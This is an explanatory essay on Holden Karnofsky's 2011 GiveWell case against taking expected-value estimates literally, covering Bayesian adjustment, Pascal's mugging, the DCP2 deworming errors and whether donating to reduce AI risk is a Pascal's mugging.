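# GiveWell's case against literal expected-value estimates, and whether giving to reduce AI risk is a Pascal's mugging

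## Expected value, prior beliefs and Pascal's mugging

In August 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a blog post arguing that donors should not take rough calculations of a gift's benefits at face value. He argued that the rougher the calculation, the more a donor should adjust it toward what seemed likely beforehand. His argument was aimed partly at appeals based on a tiny chance of a vast benefit, including some from people who wanted GiveWell to recommend work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). By 2016 he was leading Open Philanthropy, a much richer organisation, into that field, arguing that the chances involved were not tiny. The dispute is about whether giving to reduce AI risk is a "Pascal's mugging", philosophers' name for a case in which an enormous promised payoff seems to oblige people to act on a claim they hardly believe.

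### GiveWell and Open Philanthropy

GiveWell began as the spare-time project of eight friends in finance who wanted to know where to donate. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs in 2007, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*, and made it a full-time organisation with $300,000 from former coworkers. It was still small in 2011, when it moved $5,285,992 to the charities it recommended. Its first choice for most of that year was VillageReach, which works on health-systems logistics in Africa. In November it switched to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets at about $5 each. GiveWell's *Top Charities* (2011) lists what the staff looked for: a strong documented track record, highly cost-effective activities and a concrete need for more money.

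A charity that hopes to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe has trouble meeting the first of those criteria. Readers had asked Karnofsky several times about one such charity, the Singularity Institute, which was concerned with the risks of AI far more capable than humans. He replied in 2010 in a short GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit*. He believed that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for a donor.

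Three weeks after the 2011 post on expected value, Karnofsky (2011) set aside about a quarter of GiveWell's research time for giving opportunities of any form in any sector, in *Announcing GiveWell Labs*. GiveWell ran Labs with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 because it was becoming very different from GiveWell's search for evidence-backed charities (Karnofsky, 2014, *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*). It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, for reasons it gives in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Karnofsky left in April 2024 and joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025.

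### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates the idea with a coin. A game costs $1 to play and pays $3 on heads and nothing on tails, so the player ends up either $2 ahead or $1 behind:

(2 × ½) + (−1 × ½) = ½

Playing has an expected value of 50 cents, and staying out has an expected value of zero. Under standard decision theory, a person should therefore play, at least if they value money at face value. The 50 cents is an average over many plays, and no single game pays that amount.

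A donor can make the same calculation with lives. Suppose a donation would certainly save 10 people if spent on bed nets. If spent on medical research, it would have a 1 percent chance of saving 2,000 people and would otherwise save nobody. The research has an expected value of 20 lives, twice that of the nets, so a donor who maximises expected value will choose it while expecting it to fail. Plenty of people would find that reasonable. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 20 billion people, most of whom would have to live in the future, also has an expected value of 20 lives. Many of the same people hesitate at this second gamble, but a strict maximiser has no reason to treat it differently from the first.

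### Prior and posterior

A *prior* is the probability a person assigns before considering a particular piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability they assign afterwards.

Suppose a fire breaks out in a certain house on one evening in 10,000. The smoke alarm always sounds when there is a fire, but burnt toast or a failing battery also sets it off on one evening in a hundred. Before the alarm sounds, the householder's prior probability of a fire that evening is 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 evenings the alarm would sound about 101 times, only one of them for a fire, so the posterior probability after hearing it is about 1 in 101, or just under 1 percent. Hearing the alarm raises the probability of a fire almost a hundredfold, but a fire is still unlikely.

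The less reliable the alarm, the less it should change the householder's estimate of the probability of a fire. If it went off falsely on one evening in ten, hearing it would raise that probability only to about 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky's 2011 post applied the same principle to charity, treating an estimate of a gift's benefits as a noisy signal and combining it with a prior.

Even if the probability is only 1 percent, the householder should get up and look, because looking takes little effort and the possible loss is large. This is not paradoxical, and it is a useful comparison for cases with more extreme numbers.

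### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, introduced the thought experiment in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagined a person who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows, one fewer than in the mugger's number, give a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers tall.

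In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger stops Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, in a dark alley, but he has forgotten his gun and has to rely on argument. He offers to come to Pascal's house the next day with ten times whatever is in his wallet if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines, and puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then raises his offer to 2,000 times the wallet's contents. The wallet holds 10 livres, so Pascal would be giving up 10 livres for an expected return of 20.

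Pascal can reasonably answer that his estimate of 1 in 1,000 applied to a promise of 100 livres, and that a promise of 20,000 is much less credible because he doubts the mugger has that much money. A bigger promise doesn't help the mugger if its credibility falls faster than the amount rises.

The mugger then offers happy life instead of money. He says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite amount of it. Pascal thinks this is absurd but admits that it is possible, and gives it a probability of one in a quadrillion. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will also keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. The contents of his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair exchange. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days, compared with the one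 day his wallet is worth. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

### Why doubt does not seem to help

Pascal loses once he assigns a single probability to every promise the mugger might make, because the mugger can then make the promise as large as he needs. If the wallet is worth *c* and the probability is *p*, handing it over has the higher expected value whenever the promise is worth more than *c*/*p*. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger would only have had to promise more. At a probability of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, a promise of 10<sup>32</sup> happy days again has an expected value of 100 happy days. Only a probability of exactly zero would protect Pascal, but a person who assigns zero to a claim can never come to believe it, whatever the evidence.

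The natural remedy is the one Pascal used in the first half of the conversation, which is to believe bigger promises less. Yudkowsky's version is built to defeat it. He was thinking of Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which the prior probability of a hypothesis halves with every bit added to the shortest computer program that describes it. Very large numbers can have very short descriptions. Going from 3↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑3 takes one more keystroke. Suppose that each extra arrow adds as much as ten bits to the description, so that the threat becomes about a thousand times less probable, and that a threat to kill 27 people by magic starts at one in a quadrillion:

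| People threatened | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 = 27 | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> | about 0.00000000000003 |
| 3↑↑3, about 7.6 trillion | 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> | about 0.000008 |
| 3↑↑↑3, a tower of 7.6 trillion threes | 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> | too many to write out |

The first two threats are negligible. By the third, dividing by 10<sup>21</sup> makes no noticeable difference. Yudkowsky's comparison used a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

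The possibility that the mugger would kill all those people because the victim paid cancels the threat only if the two possibilities are exactly equally likely. If the threat makes the deaths even slightly more likely after a refusal than after a payment, that difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else in the calculation.

Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but that he had no satisfactory solution. He worried that an AI that ranked its actions strictly by this kind of calculation would have no way to overrule the result, whereas a person can simply refuse. Philosophers and others have since proposed solutions, including priors that fall as fast as the stakes rise and a rule of ignoring probabilities below some threshold, but all of them are contested.

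### How the mugging differs from Pascal's wager

The name refers to an argument in Pascal's *Pensées* for believing in God. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has some finite value. With *p* as the probability that God exists and *f*<sub>1</sub> as the value of having wagered for a God who does not, the expected value of the wager is

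∞ × *p* + *f*<sub>1</sub> × (1 − *p*) = ∞

for any *p* above zero, while wagering against God has only a finite expected value. So one ought to wager for God, however improbable God may be.

Some critics doubt that infinite value makes sense, or that a human being could enjoy it. Others point out that there are many possible gods, including ones who would punish belief in the Christian God, and Yudkowsky adds a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven. The expected reward from any such god is also infinite if the god's probability is above zero. Half of infinity and a billionth of infinity are both infinity, so the calculation gives no reason to choose one god over another, even if one is much likelier.

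None of this helps against the mugger, who assures Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite". Finite expected values can be ranked, so the likelier of two equally large promises is worth more, and rival possibilities do not automatically tie. The mugger does need a victim whose values have no upper limit. Bostrom's Pascal says that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and so on without limit. Someone who thought that no number of happy days could be worth more than, say, a million times the contents of the wallet would be safe at these odds. Such a limit is harder to defend when other people's lives are at stake, because it implies that beyond some point further deaths hardly matter.

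### Astronomical stakes without a mugger

Donors also encounter numbers like these outside the thought experiment. In the 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could sustain some 10<sup>23</sup> human beings at a time if people settled around its stars, and vastly more if minds could run on computers. Each second of delay in settling it would then forgo more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction loses all of it. For a utilitarian who counts possible future people equally with present ones, he calculated, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential)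 by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If survival would lead to a future with 10<sup>23</sup> people alive at once, even reducing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 100 billion of those lives in expectation, more than any bed-net charity could save.

Like the mugger's offer, the calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous stake, but the stake comes from counting stars rather than from a stranger's claim. Whether this difference rescues the argument is disputed. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub tries to get a pint of beer using only plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect it.

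### When a high-stakes argument is Pascalian

An argument is Pascalian if it depends on enormous stakes outweighing a minute probability. A large payoff alone does not make it so. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky complained that people hear of a big payoff, notice that the argument would go through even if the probability were tiny, and conclude that the probability *is* tiny. His example was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, which he thought had a significant chance of working. On his account, Pascal's wager fails because the probability is minute and because equally minute probabilities offer the opposite payoff for the same act. A critic who rejects another argument on the same grounds has to show that both are true of it.

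A small probability is also not obviously enough to make something a Pascal's mugging. In the comments under GiveWell's 2010 post, the philosopher Nick Beckstead pointed out that a voter in some American swing states has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and that nobody thinks such a voter is being mugged. Similarly, the probability that matters to donors is that of their money changing the outcome, which may be far smaller than the probability of an AI catastrophe.

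Karnofsky agreed that low probabilities were not the problem. He wrote that if there were one chance in a billion of a disaster killing a billion people, he would give money to prevent it, provided he was very confident in those numbers. He used the term "Pascal's mugging" for situations in which he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low, and could not bring himself to name a number low enough to justify saying no. In 2010 he felt this way about the projects he had discussed for reducing the risk of human extinction. Beckstead answered that one can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it is above some minimum, such as one in a million.

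Is donating to reduce AI risk closer to prudently getting up to check the smoke alarm, or to Pascal being robbed in the alley? Does the answer depend on how small the probability is, or on how little evidence anyone has for estimating it?

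## How GiveWell's Bayesian adjustment works

Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's blog post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that thin evidence is the main problem with such estimates, and that ordinary probability theory shows how much it matters. He was addressing donors who relied on calculation more than GiveWell did. He called their method the explicit expected-value approach, or EEV. A donor using EEV writes down a formula for the good that a dollar does, fills it in with figures that are often guesses, and ranks charities by the result. The donor may admit that the estimate is very rough but still treat it as the expected value, on the grounds that it is unbiased, meaning as likely to be too low as too high. If the charity might waste three-quarters of its money, the donor divides by four and still gets an excellent result. The method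 gives no preference to well-grounded estimates over shaky ones.

### The arguments he opposed

One of Karnofsky's examples came from a 2010 exchange with Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give more and to choose charities by their cost-effectiveness. Will Crouch, a philosopher there who later changed his surname to MacAskill, was defending Deworm the World, a charity that spent about 74 percent of its money helping to run and expand programmes that treat children for parasitic worms. For the sake of argument, Crouch assumed that it wasted the rest. The Disease Control Priorities report (DCP2), a standard reference, estimated that deworming cost $3.40 per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) averted. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Dividing by 0.74 gave $4.60, still slightly better than the most favourable figure for tuberculosis treatment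 and far better than bed nets. Crouch concluded that donors could recommend the charity without finding out what the other 26 percent achieved.

The calculation makes a harsh assumption about the 26 percent but uses the $3.40 figure unchecked. Karnofsky had already examined that figure in March 2010, in GiveWell's *Cost-effectiveness estimates*, and found that a well-known trial in Kenya put the cost of treatment with the same drug at $280 per DALY. In 2011, mistakes came to light in the spreadsheets behind the DCP2 figure that had made it too low by a factor of about 100. The corrected cost was $326, according to Giving What We Can's *neglected tropical diseases are they cost effective to treat*, which adds that the correction was probably too pessimistic. The error was far larger than Crouch's allowance for waste, which had raised the cost by about a third.

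GiveWell also criticized the Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy, a website whose figures implied that a dollar spent on lobbying for more foreign aid did between 8 and 22 times as much good as a dollar given to VillageReach. Its author, Gordon Irlam, asked how big each problem was and how much it would cost to do something about it. In Katja Grace's interview *Gordon Irlam* (2014), he estimated that he had spent between 200 and 600 hours on the Guide over about ten years. By then hostile AI was at the top of his list, at $100,000 to $11 million of social value per dollar. The Guide ranked causes by the upper end of the range, so a cause could rank higher just because its value was harder to estimate.

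Karnofsky had also met many people who thought that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support. They argued that saving the human race would be so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" would put these charities ahead of all others. He regarded Pascal's mugging as the same reasoning taken to an absurd conclusion.

### Objections from common sense

Karnofsky disliked such arguments long before he had a mathematical case against them. He imagined that he could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but also had a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Under EEV, he should apparently fund the research instead of saving the child.

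He also worried about what would happen if most donors gave this way. A charity would do best by announcing that it worked on whatever programme had the highest estimated value and then disclosing as little as possible, since the details might show that it was achieving less. People would also have little reason to check attractive claims. If they thought that trying to manipulate the weather had an enormous expected value, testing whether they could do it would seem to take money from the best cause available.

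A careful maximiser can answer some of these objections by counting more in the calculation, including the high expected value of checking a claim before spending a large sum on it and the effect of donors' habits on how charities behave. But Karnofsky's simplest example does not depend on the donor leaving anything out. One restaurant has 200 Yelp reviews averaging 4.75 stars, and a newer one has three reviews averaging 5. Most people would pick the older restaurant, and they would be right to do so even if every reviewer was honest.

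Karnofsky trusted these intuitions more than the formal argument he built on them. He wrote that he would probably still oppose EEV even if the formal argument was flawed, at least until someone answered the informal objections too.

### The beer formula

Yelp did not disclose how it ranked restaurants, but a similar site, BeerAdvocate, published the formula it used for beers:

score = *v*/(*v* + *m*) × *R* + *m*/(*v* + *m*) × *C*

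*R* is the beer's average rating, *v* is the number of reviews, and *C* is the average across all the beers on the list, which was 3.66 stars at the time. The site had chosen to set *m* at 10. In effect, every beer starts with ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars. A beer with a single five-star review scores 3.78. Ten five-star reviews bring it to 4.33, and a hundred bring it to 4.88. With the same settings, the newer restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

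The choice of *m* is a judgement about how strongly to presume that a beer is average. BeerAdvocate gave no reason for choosing 10 over 1 or 100. Karnofsky believed that it had once used a higher number, and that lowering it had let little-known beers with high ratings overtake the mainstream ones at the top of the list. (The restaurants are less sensitive. Even with *m* at 1, the older one wins by 4.74 to 4.67.)

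For charities, *C* is a problem as well. A beer site can calculate the average rating of its beers, but nobody knows the average amount of good that a deworming charity does per dollar. It is also unclear whether the average should be taken across deworming charities, health charities, or all charities.

### The normal model

An estimate of a charity's cost-effectiveness doesn't come with a number of reviews, so GiveWell's post bases the weights on the estimate error, which is how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request.

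The model rests on two assumptions. The first is that before the donor sees the estimate, their beliefs about the charity's true value follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of the mean.) The second is that the estimate, *E*, equals the true value plus a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation *s*.

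Bayes's rule then multiplies two curves together. One gives the prior probability of each possible true value, and the other gives the probability of arriving at the estimate *E* if that value were the true one. The product, once rescaled, is another bell curve, with a mean of

(*μ*/*σ*² + *E*/*s*²) ÷ (1/*σ*² + 1/*s*²)

The mean of the new curve is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate. Each weight is proportional to one divided by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so doubling the estimate's standard deviation cuts its weight relative to the prior to a quarter. The variance of the new curve is 1 ÷ (1/*σ*² + 1/*s*²).

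The beer formula has the same structure. The average of *v* independent reviews has 1/*v* the variance of a single review, so its weight grows in proportion to *v*. Setting *m* at 10 amounts to assuming that the variance among reviews of any one beer is ten times the variance in true quality across beers.

Karnofsky's illustrations use a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 10. In other words, someone claims that an action is ten standard deviations better than average. How much of this the donor should believe depends on the error:

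| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | about 1% | about 0.1 |

With an error of 0.5, the estimate has a weight of 1/0.5², or 4, and the prior has a weight of 1, so the adjusted estimate is (0 × 1 + 10 × 4) ÷ 5, or 8. With an error of 10, the true value could easily be zero, and the estimate hardly changes the donor's beliefs.

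All three estimates are unbiased, which explains the parenthesis in the post's title. A method is unbiased if its errors average zero for charities of any given true value. Even so, the true values of charities with an estimate of 10 may not average 10. When outstanding charities are rare and errors are large, most charities with outstanding estimates are ordinary ones whose value was overestimated.

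When Karnofsky also published GiveWell's post on the forum Less Wrong, Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the prior and the evidence in these illustrations could not both be right. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gives almost no probability to a value near 10, so someone who got a precise estimate of 10 should ask what had gone wrong. Another reader thought the numbers were artificial, chosen to make the effect easy to see.

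In his 2010 exchange with Karnofsky about an earlier GiveWell post, Crouch argued that symmetrical uncertainty gives donors no reason to lower an estimate unless they are averse to risk. Karnofsky replied with an example about two men, Alan and Bob, whose heights have been measured very unreliably at 100 inches and 20 inches. He asked whether half of Alan's height is greater than all of Bob's. Taken literally, the measurements imply that it is, since half of 100 is 50. But men average 69 inches, with a standard deviation of 3. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of, say, 30 inches, the formula gives estimates of 69.3 inches for Alan and 68.5 for Bob, so half of Alan's height is only about 35 inches. Karnofsky thought that, in the same way, a charity with a spectacular estimate and a lot of waste could be a worse choice than a well-run charity with a modest estimate.

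Estimates of cost-effectiveness tend to differ by multiples, so the adjustment is applied to their logarithms. Karnofsky guessed that error accounted for about as much of the variation among the DCP2 figures as real differences did. In that case the adjustment halves the logarithm, which means taking the square root of the ratio. A programme that seems 100 times as good as a typical one should count as about 10 times as good, and a fivefold advantage shrinks to about 2.2. By Karnofsky's first rough calculation, a charity running the "fivefold" programme could lose its whole advantage if it were half as effective an organisation as its rival. With the square root, it would still be slightly ahead, but either way the decision depends on facts about the organisations, which Crouch had thought donors could do without.

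### The mugger's claim

Karnofsky also used this formula against Pascal's mugger. He told GiveWell's readers on Less Wrong that, as far as he knew, nobody had proposed this solution before.

Suppose that a person's experience of life has given them a prior for the value of their actions, and let one unit be the standard deviation of that prior, so that it again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mugger claims that paying him is worth *X* units. He offers no support for the claim, so the right figure could easily be 0 or 2*X*, and Karnofsky represents this by giving the error a standard deviation of *X*. The claim then has a weight of 1/*X*², against 1 for the prior, and the posterior mean is

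(*X* × 1/*X*²) ÷ (1 + 1/*X*²) = *X*/(*X*² + 1)

For large *X* this is just under 1/*X*. Beyond *X* = 1, the mugger's promise is worth less the more he promises. This matched Karnofsky's intuition that a threat to harm one person unless he handed over $10 should worry him more than a threat to harm 100 people, and that a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3 people should worry him least.

Someone using EEV would treat the claim differently. They might say that even if there is a 99.99 percent chance that the mugger is talking nonsense, a 0.01 percent chance of *X* remains, so paying is worth at least 0.0001*X*. This sounds cautious, and for small claims it is:

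| Claimed value, *X* | After a 99.99% discount | After the Bayesian adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | about 0.000001 |

For a claim of a million units, the discounted value is still 100 standard deviations, which is more than almost any other use of $10 would achieve. The adjusted value is a millionth of one standard deviation, or 100 million times smaller.

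The two methods give different results because the discount assigns a fixed one-in-10,000 chance that the claim is exactly right, however large the claim is. Under a normal prior, the probability of a very large value falls far faster than the value rises. Yudkowsky had designed his version of the mugging to rule out this response, by assuming a prior under which enormous numbers stay fairly probable. Karnofsky's result requires a prior in which the probability of large values falls quickly, and an error that grows in proportion to the claim. Critics later attacked both assumptions.

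### Discounts and blank priors

Karnofsky had seen donors who felt their estimates were too optimistic and multiplied them by 1 percent, 10 percent or 20 percent. He objected that the size of the adjustment should depend on how weak the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far apart the two are, and that these percentages had no clear connection to those factors. In the mugger's case, a discount of 99.99 percent is much too large for a claim of 1, about right for a claim of 100 and far too small for a claim of a million.

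Other donors told Karnofsky that their priors were very weak, or "uninformative", so they could take rough estimates more or less literally. The formula allows this. If the prior in the earlier illustration had a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 would be adjusted to 9.999 instead of 0.1. Karnofsky replied that nobody is that ignorant. He said that anyone who has done things and seen the results knows something about how much good an action usually does, and that ignoring this knowledge means throwing away evidence. He accepted that a prior based on such experience should be wide, but even a wide prior can matter a great deal when the estimate is more uncertain than the prior.

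### Why he would not compute it

Karnofsky argued for the adjustment but declined to calculate one for any actual charity. That would have required numbers for both the prior and the error, and he thought that reasonable ones could not usually be found. In the comments, a reader named David Barry showed how much the result depends on these numbers. He took the DCP2 figure of $100 per life saved for one deworming programme and assumed that it lay in the top 5 percent. The typical cost per life saved is then about $260 if the middle 95 percent of charities span one order of magnitude, about $670 if they span two, and about $4,500 if they span four.

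Karnofsky believed that his brain drew on much experience he could not list or justify, and that a prior built only from what he could write down would often be less accurate than his gut feeling. He conceded that people can use trusting their gut as an excuse to believe what they want, and that outsiders can check a formula for fairness. But when the inputs were too rough, he preferred to present an intuition as an intuition and let others argue with it.

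The mathematics therefore shows only that a person with a certain kind of prior should ignore the mugger. A donor whose prior gives enormous effects a higher probability can apply Bayes's rule just as correctly and reach a different answer. To settle the disagreement, they would have to argue about their priors.

GiveWell's post offers rules of thumb instead of a calculation. Karnofsky wanted more evidence for actions that demanded more of him. He asked how much of the variation among estimates came from real differences and how much from error. He gave extra weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis supported, an idea he developed further that November in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. He expected little of charities in general, because the longer GiveWell's staff examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism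 they found. Unless the evidence was strong, he also hesitated to accept arguments that defied common sense, since an absurd-seeming conclusion probably lay far outside his prior. This last rule counts most against AI risk charities, because almost any claim about an unprecedented technology will sound strange to someone whose prior comes from everyday life.

GiveWell still adjusts its estimates largely by judgement. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, from December 2023, describes how staff mark down doubtful inputs one at a time. They cut the estimated effect of childhood deworming on adult income by 87 percent, because nobody has replicated the finding and it seems implausibly large beside the small effects on schooling. They take the trials of seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value. They also found that they had relied on noisy raw test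 results when they marked down bed nets for insecticide resistance by 59 percent in Chad but only 14 percent in neighbouring Nigeria.

GiveWell does not write its priors as mathematical distributions because it thinks doing so would take a lot of time, remain very subjective and make its models harder for outsiders to follow. It also does not know whether its adjustments bring its estimates closer to the truth, since it typically cannot observe the true values.

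### A goal or a method

The title of the 2011 post led some readers to think that Karnofsky was rejecting expected value altogether. Toby Ord, a philosopher and the founder of Giving What We Can, commented the next day that the post seemed to conflate whether to choose the option with the highest expected value with how to calculate that value. He considered the first fairly uncontroversial for this kind of decision. A raw estimate that ignores the prior is not a correctly calculated expected value, so Karnofsky's criticism of raw estimates was not an argument against maximizing expected value.

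Ord accepted the need for adjustment. He wrote that if a person scores 150 on one IQ test, we should expect a lower score on the next, because the population averages 100. He said that Giving What We Can had been making such adjustments informally since before its launch in 2009.

Karnofsky agreed that he was not arguing against maximising expected value, but he doubted that Ord agreed with the rest. Giving What We Can's tiers of recommended charities seemed to follow the DCP2 rankings exactly, and its website described some charities as about 100 times more effective than typical health programmes, with no adjustment. Karnofsky also thought one of Ord's papers used the same flat discount, since it allowed for a 90 percent chance that its own argument was flawed and concluded that the argument still mattered.

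Ord answered that his group quoted raw figures because it had no others. He accepted a roughly log-normal prior (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) for the DCP2 figures, but thought it the wrong distribution for Pascal's mugger and for the cases in his paper. Karnofsky thought a log-normal prior was more reasonable in those cases than Ord did, and believed that most of his own arguments would hold without it. They therefore disagreed more about extinction, where the shape of the prior matters most, than about deworming, where their views were close.

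Amodei wrote that asking whether the objection was philosophical or technical missed Karnofsky's point. He thought expected value was fine as a goal but often a poor "operating framework", by which he meant writing down probabilities and payoffs and multiplying them. He compared this to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but hopeless in practice. People can see that the rule of law is good for a country without being able to trace its effects through millions of lives.

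The commenter Jonah S. replied that the best causes may be better than the rest by several orders of magnitude, and that intuition alone often misses differences that large. He noted that GiveWell itself expected an international health charity to save a life for under $1,000. Amodei did not object to rough calculations. He thought they could inform a decision, especially by raising red flags, but could rarely settle one.

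He doubted that detailed modelling would help anyone choose between foreign aid and preventing global catastrophes. He thought most of the proposed extreme threats were poorly understood and fairly distant, and that the obstacle was finding anything useful to do about them. He wrote that if someone understood the dangers of advanced biological warfare well enough to counter them now, doing so would seem a very good bet whatever the detailed calculations showed.

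## Checking a charity from many angles instead of trusting one number

A donor who distrusts rough estimates still has to choose a charity. In his November 2011 GiveWell post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky proposed starting with charities that look good on a rough calculation and then testing them from as many angles as possible. He argued for this approach with the same mathematics he had used against Pascal's mugger.

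### What several estimates can do

As before, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a charity with a value of 1 is better than about 84 percent of charities. Each estimate has a value of *X* and an error with a standard deviation of *X*, so the charity could easily be no better than average. Suppose the donor has *K* of these estimates, all equal to *X*. Their errors are independent, so if one estimate is too high, the others are no more or less likely to be too high.

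Each estimate has a weight of 1/*X*², so together they have a weight of *K*/*X*², against 1 for the prior. The posterior mean is

(*X* × *K*/*X*²) ÷ (1 + *K*/*X*²) = *KX*/(*X*² + *K*)

With a single estimate, this is the formula from the mugger's case. Dividing its numerator and denominator by *X* gives *K*/(*X* + *K*/*X*). The two terms in the denominator always multiply to *K*, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at *X* = √*K*. The posterior mean peaks there, at √*K*/2.

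| Value of each estimate, *X* | Posterior mean, *K* = 1 | *K* = 4 | *K* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

A donor with one such estimate should never believe that a charity is more than half a standard deviation above average, however high the estimate is. With four estimates, that limit rises to 1 standard deviation, and with 25 it rises to 2.5. A donor who has a single estimate of 10 for one charity would do better to look for three more estimates of it than to look for another charity with a single estimate of 100. With 25 estimates per charity, the size of the estimates becomes a useful guide to how good a charity is, at least up to 5.

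Karnofsky thought these curves matched the way sensible people react to surprising figures. If he had calculated that bed nets saved a life for $0.0001, he would have suspected a mistake. He also tried halving the errors in the model, which has the same effect as quadrupling the number of estimates and raises the ceiling for a single estimate from 0.5 to 1. He did not offer the model as a proof, and some commenters rejected its assumptions. Carl Shulman, for example, thought the bell-curve prior was far too narrow.

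### Why estimates are rarely independent

A donor can't reach *K* = 25 by having 25 calculations done for the same charity. Karnofsky pointed out that such calculations tend to use the same background data and assumptions and leave out the same things. If they all rely on one trial and that trial was wrong, they will all be wrong.

By a standard result in statistics, *K* estimates whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another are equivalent to *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, 25 estimates count as about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of estimates counts as more than two. The ceiling on what the donor should believe drops from 2.5 to about 0.7.

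Karnofsky therefore wanted different kinds of evidence. Someone checking a bed-net charity might ask whether families sleep under the nets, whether local clinics see fewer malaria cases and whether the charity can account for its spending. Any of these checks could reveal a problem, so a good result is some evidence in the charity's favor. He accepted that each new fact would reduce the error less than a fully independent estimate. He compared the work to investigative journalism and early-stage research, where people also look for surprising claims that turn out to be true.

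GiveWell still wanted a cost-effectiveness estimate, and a charity's estimate had to clear a certain threshold. Clearing it by a wide margin did not count further in the charity's favor.

### The error in the deworming figure

Two months earlier, GiveWell had published one such investigation, into the DCP2 estimate that Crouch had relied on. At $3.41 per DALY, treating children for soil-transmitted worms was the second most cost-effective health programme in the report. The World Bank and the World Health Organization were among the publishers, and the chapter on worms had 18 authors. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes how its staff corresponded with six scholars over several months before they obtained the spreadsheet behind the figure. They found five errors in it, and correcting them raised the cost to $326.43 per DALY.

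Almost all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from curing one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The Latin American figures listed 45,060 of 208,530 schoolchildren, or about 22 percent, as having it. Whoever copied the 45,060 from a poorly labelled table had misread it in two ways. It counted all the children at risk, only about 5 percent of whom had the impairment, and it was out of a million children, not 208,530, so the correct share was about 0.23 percent.

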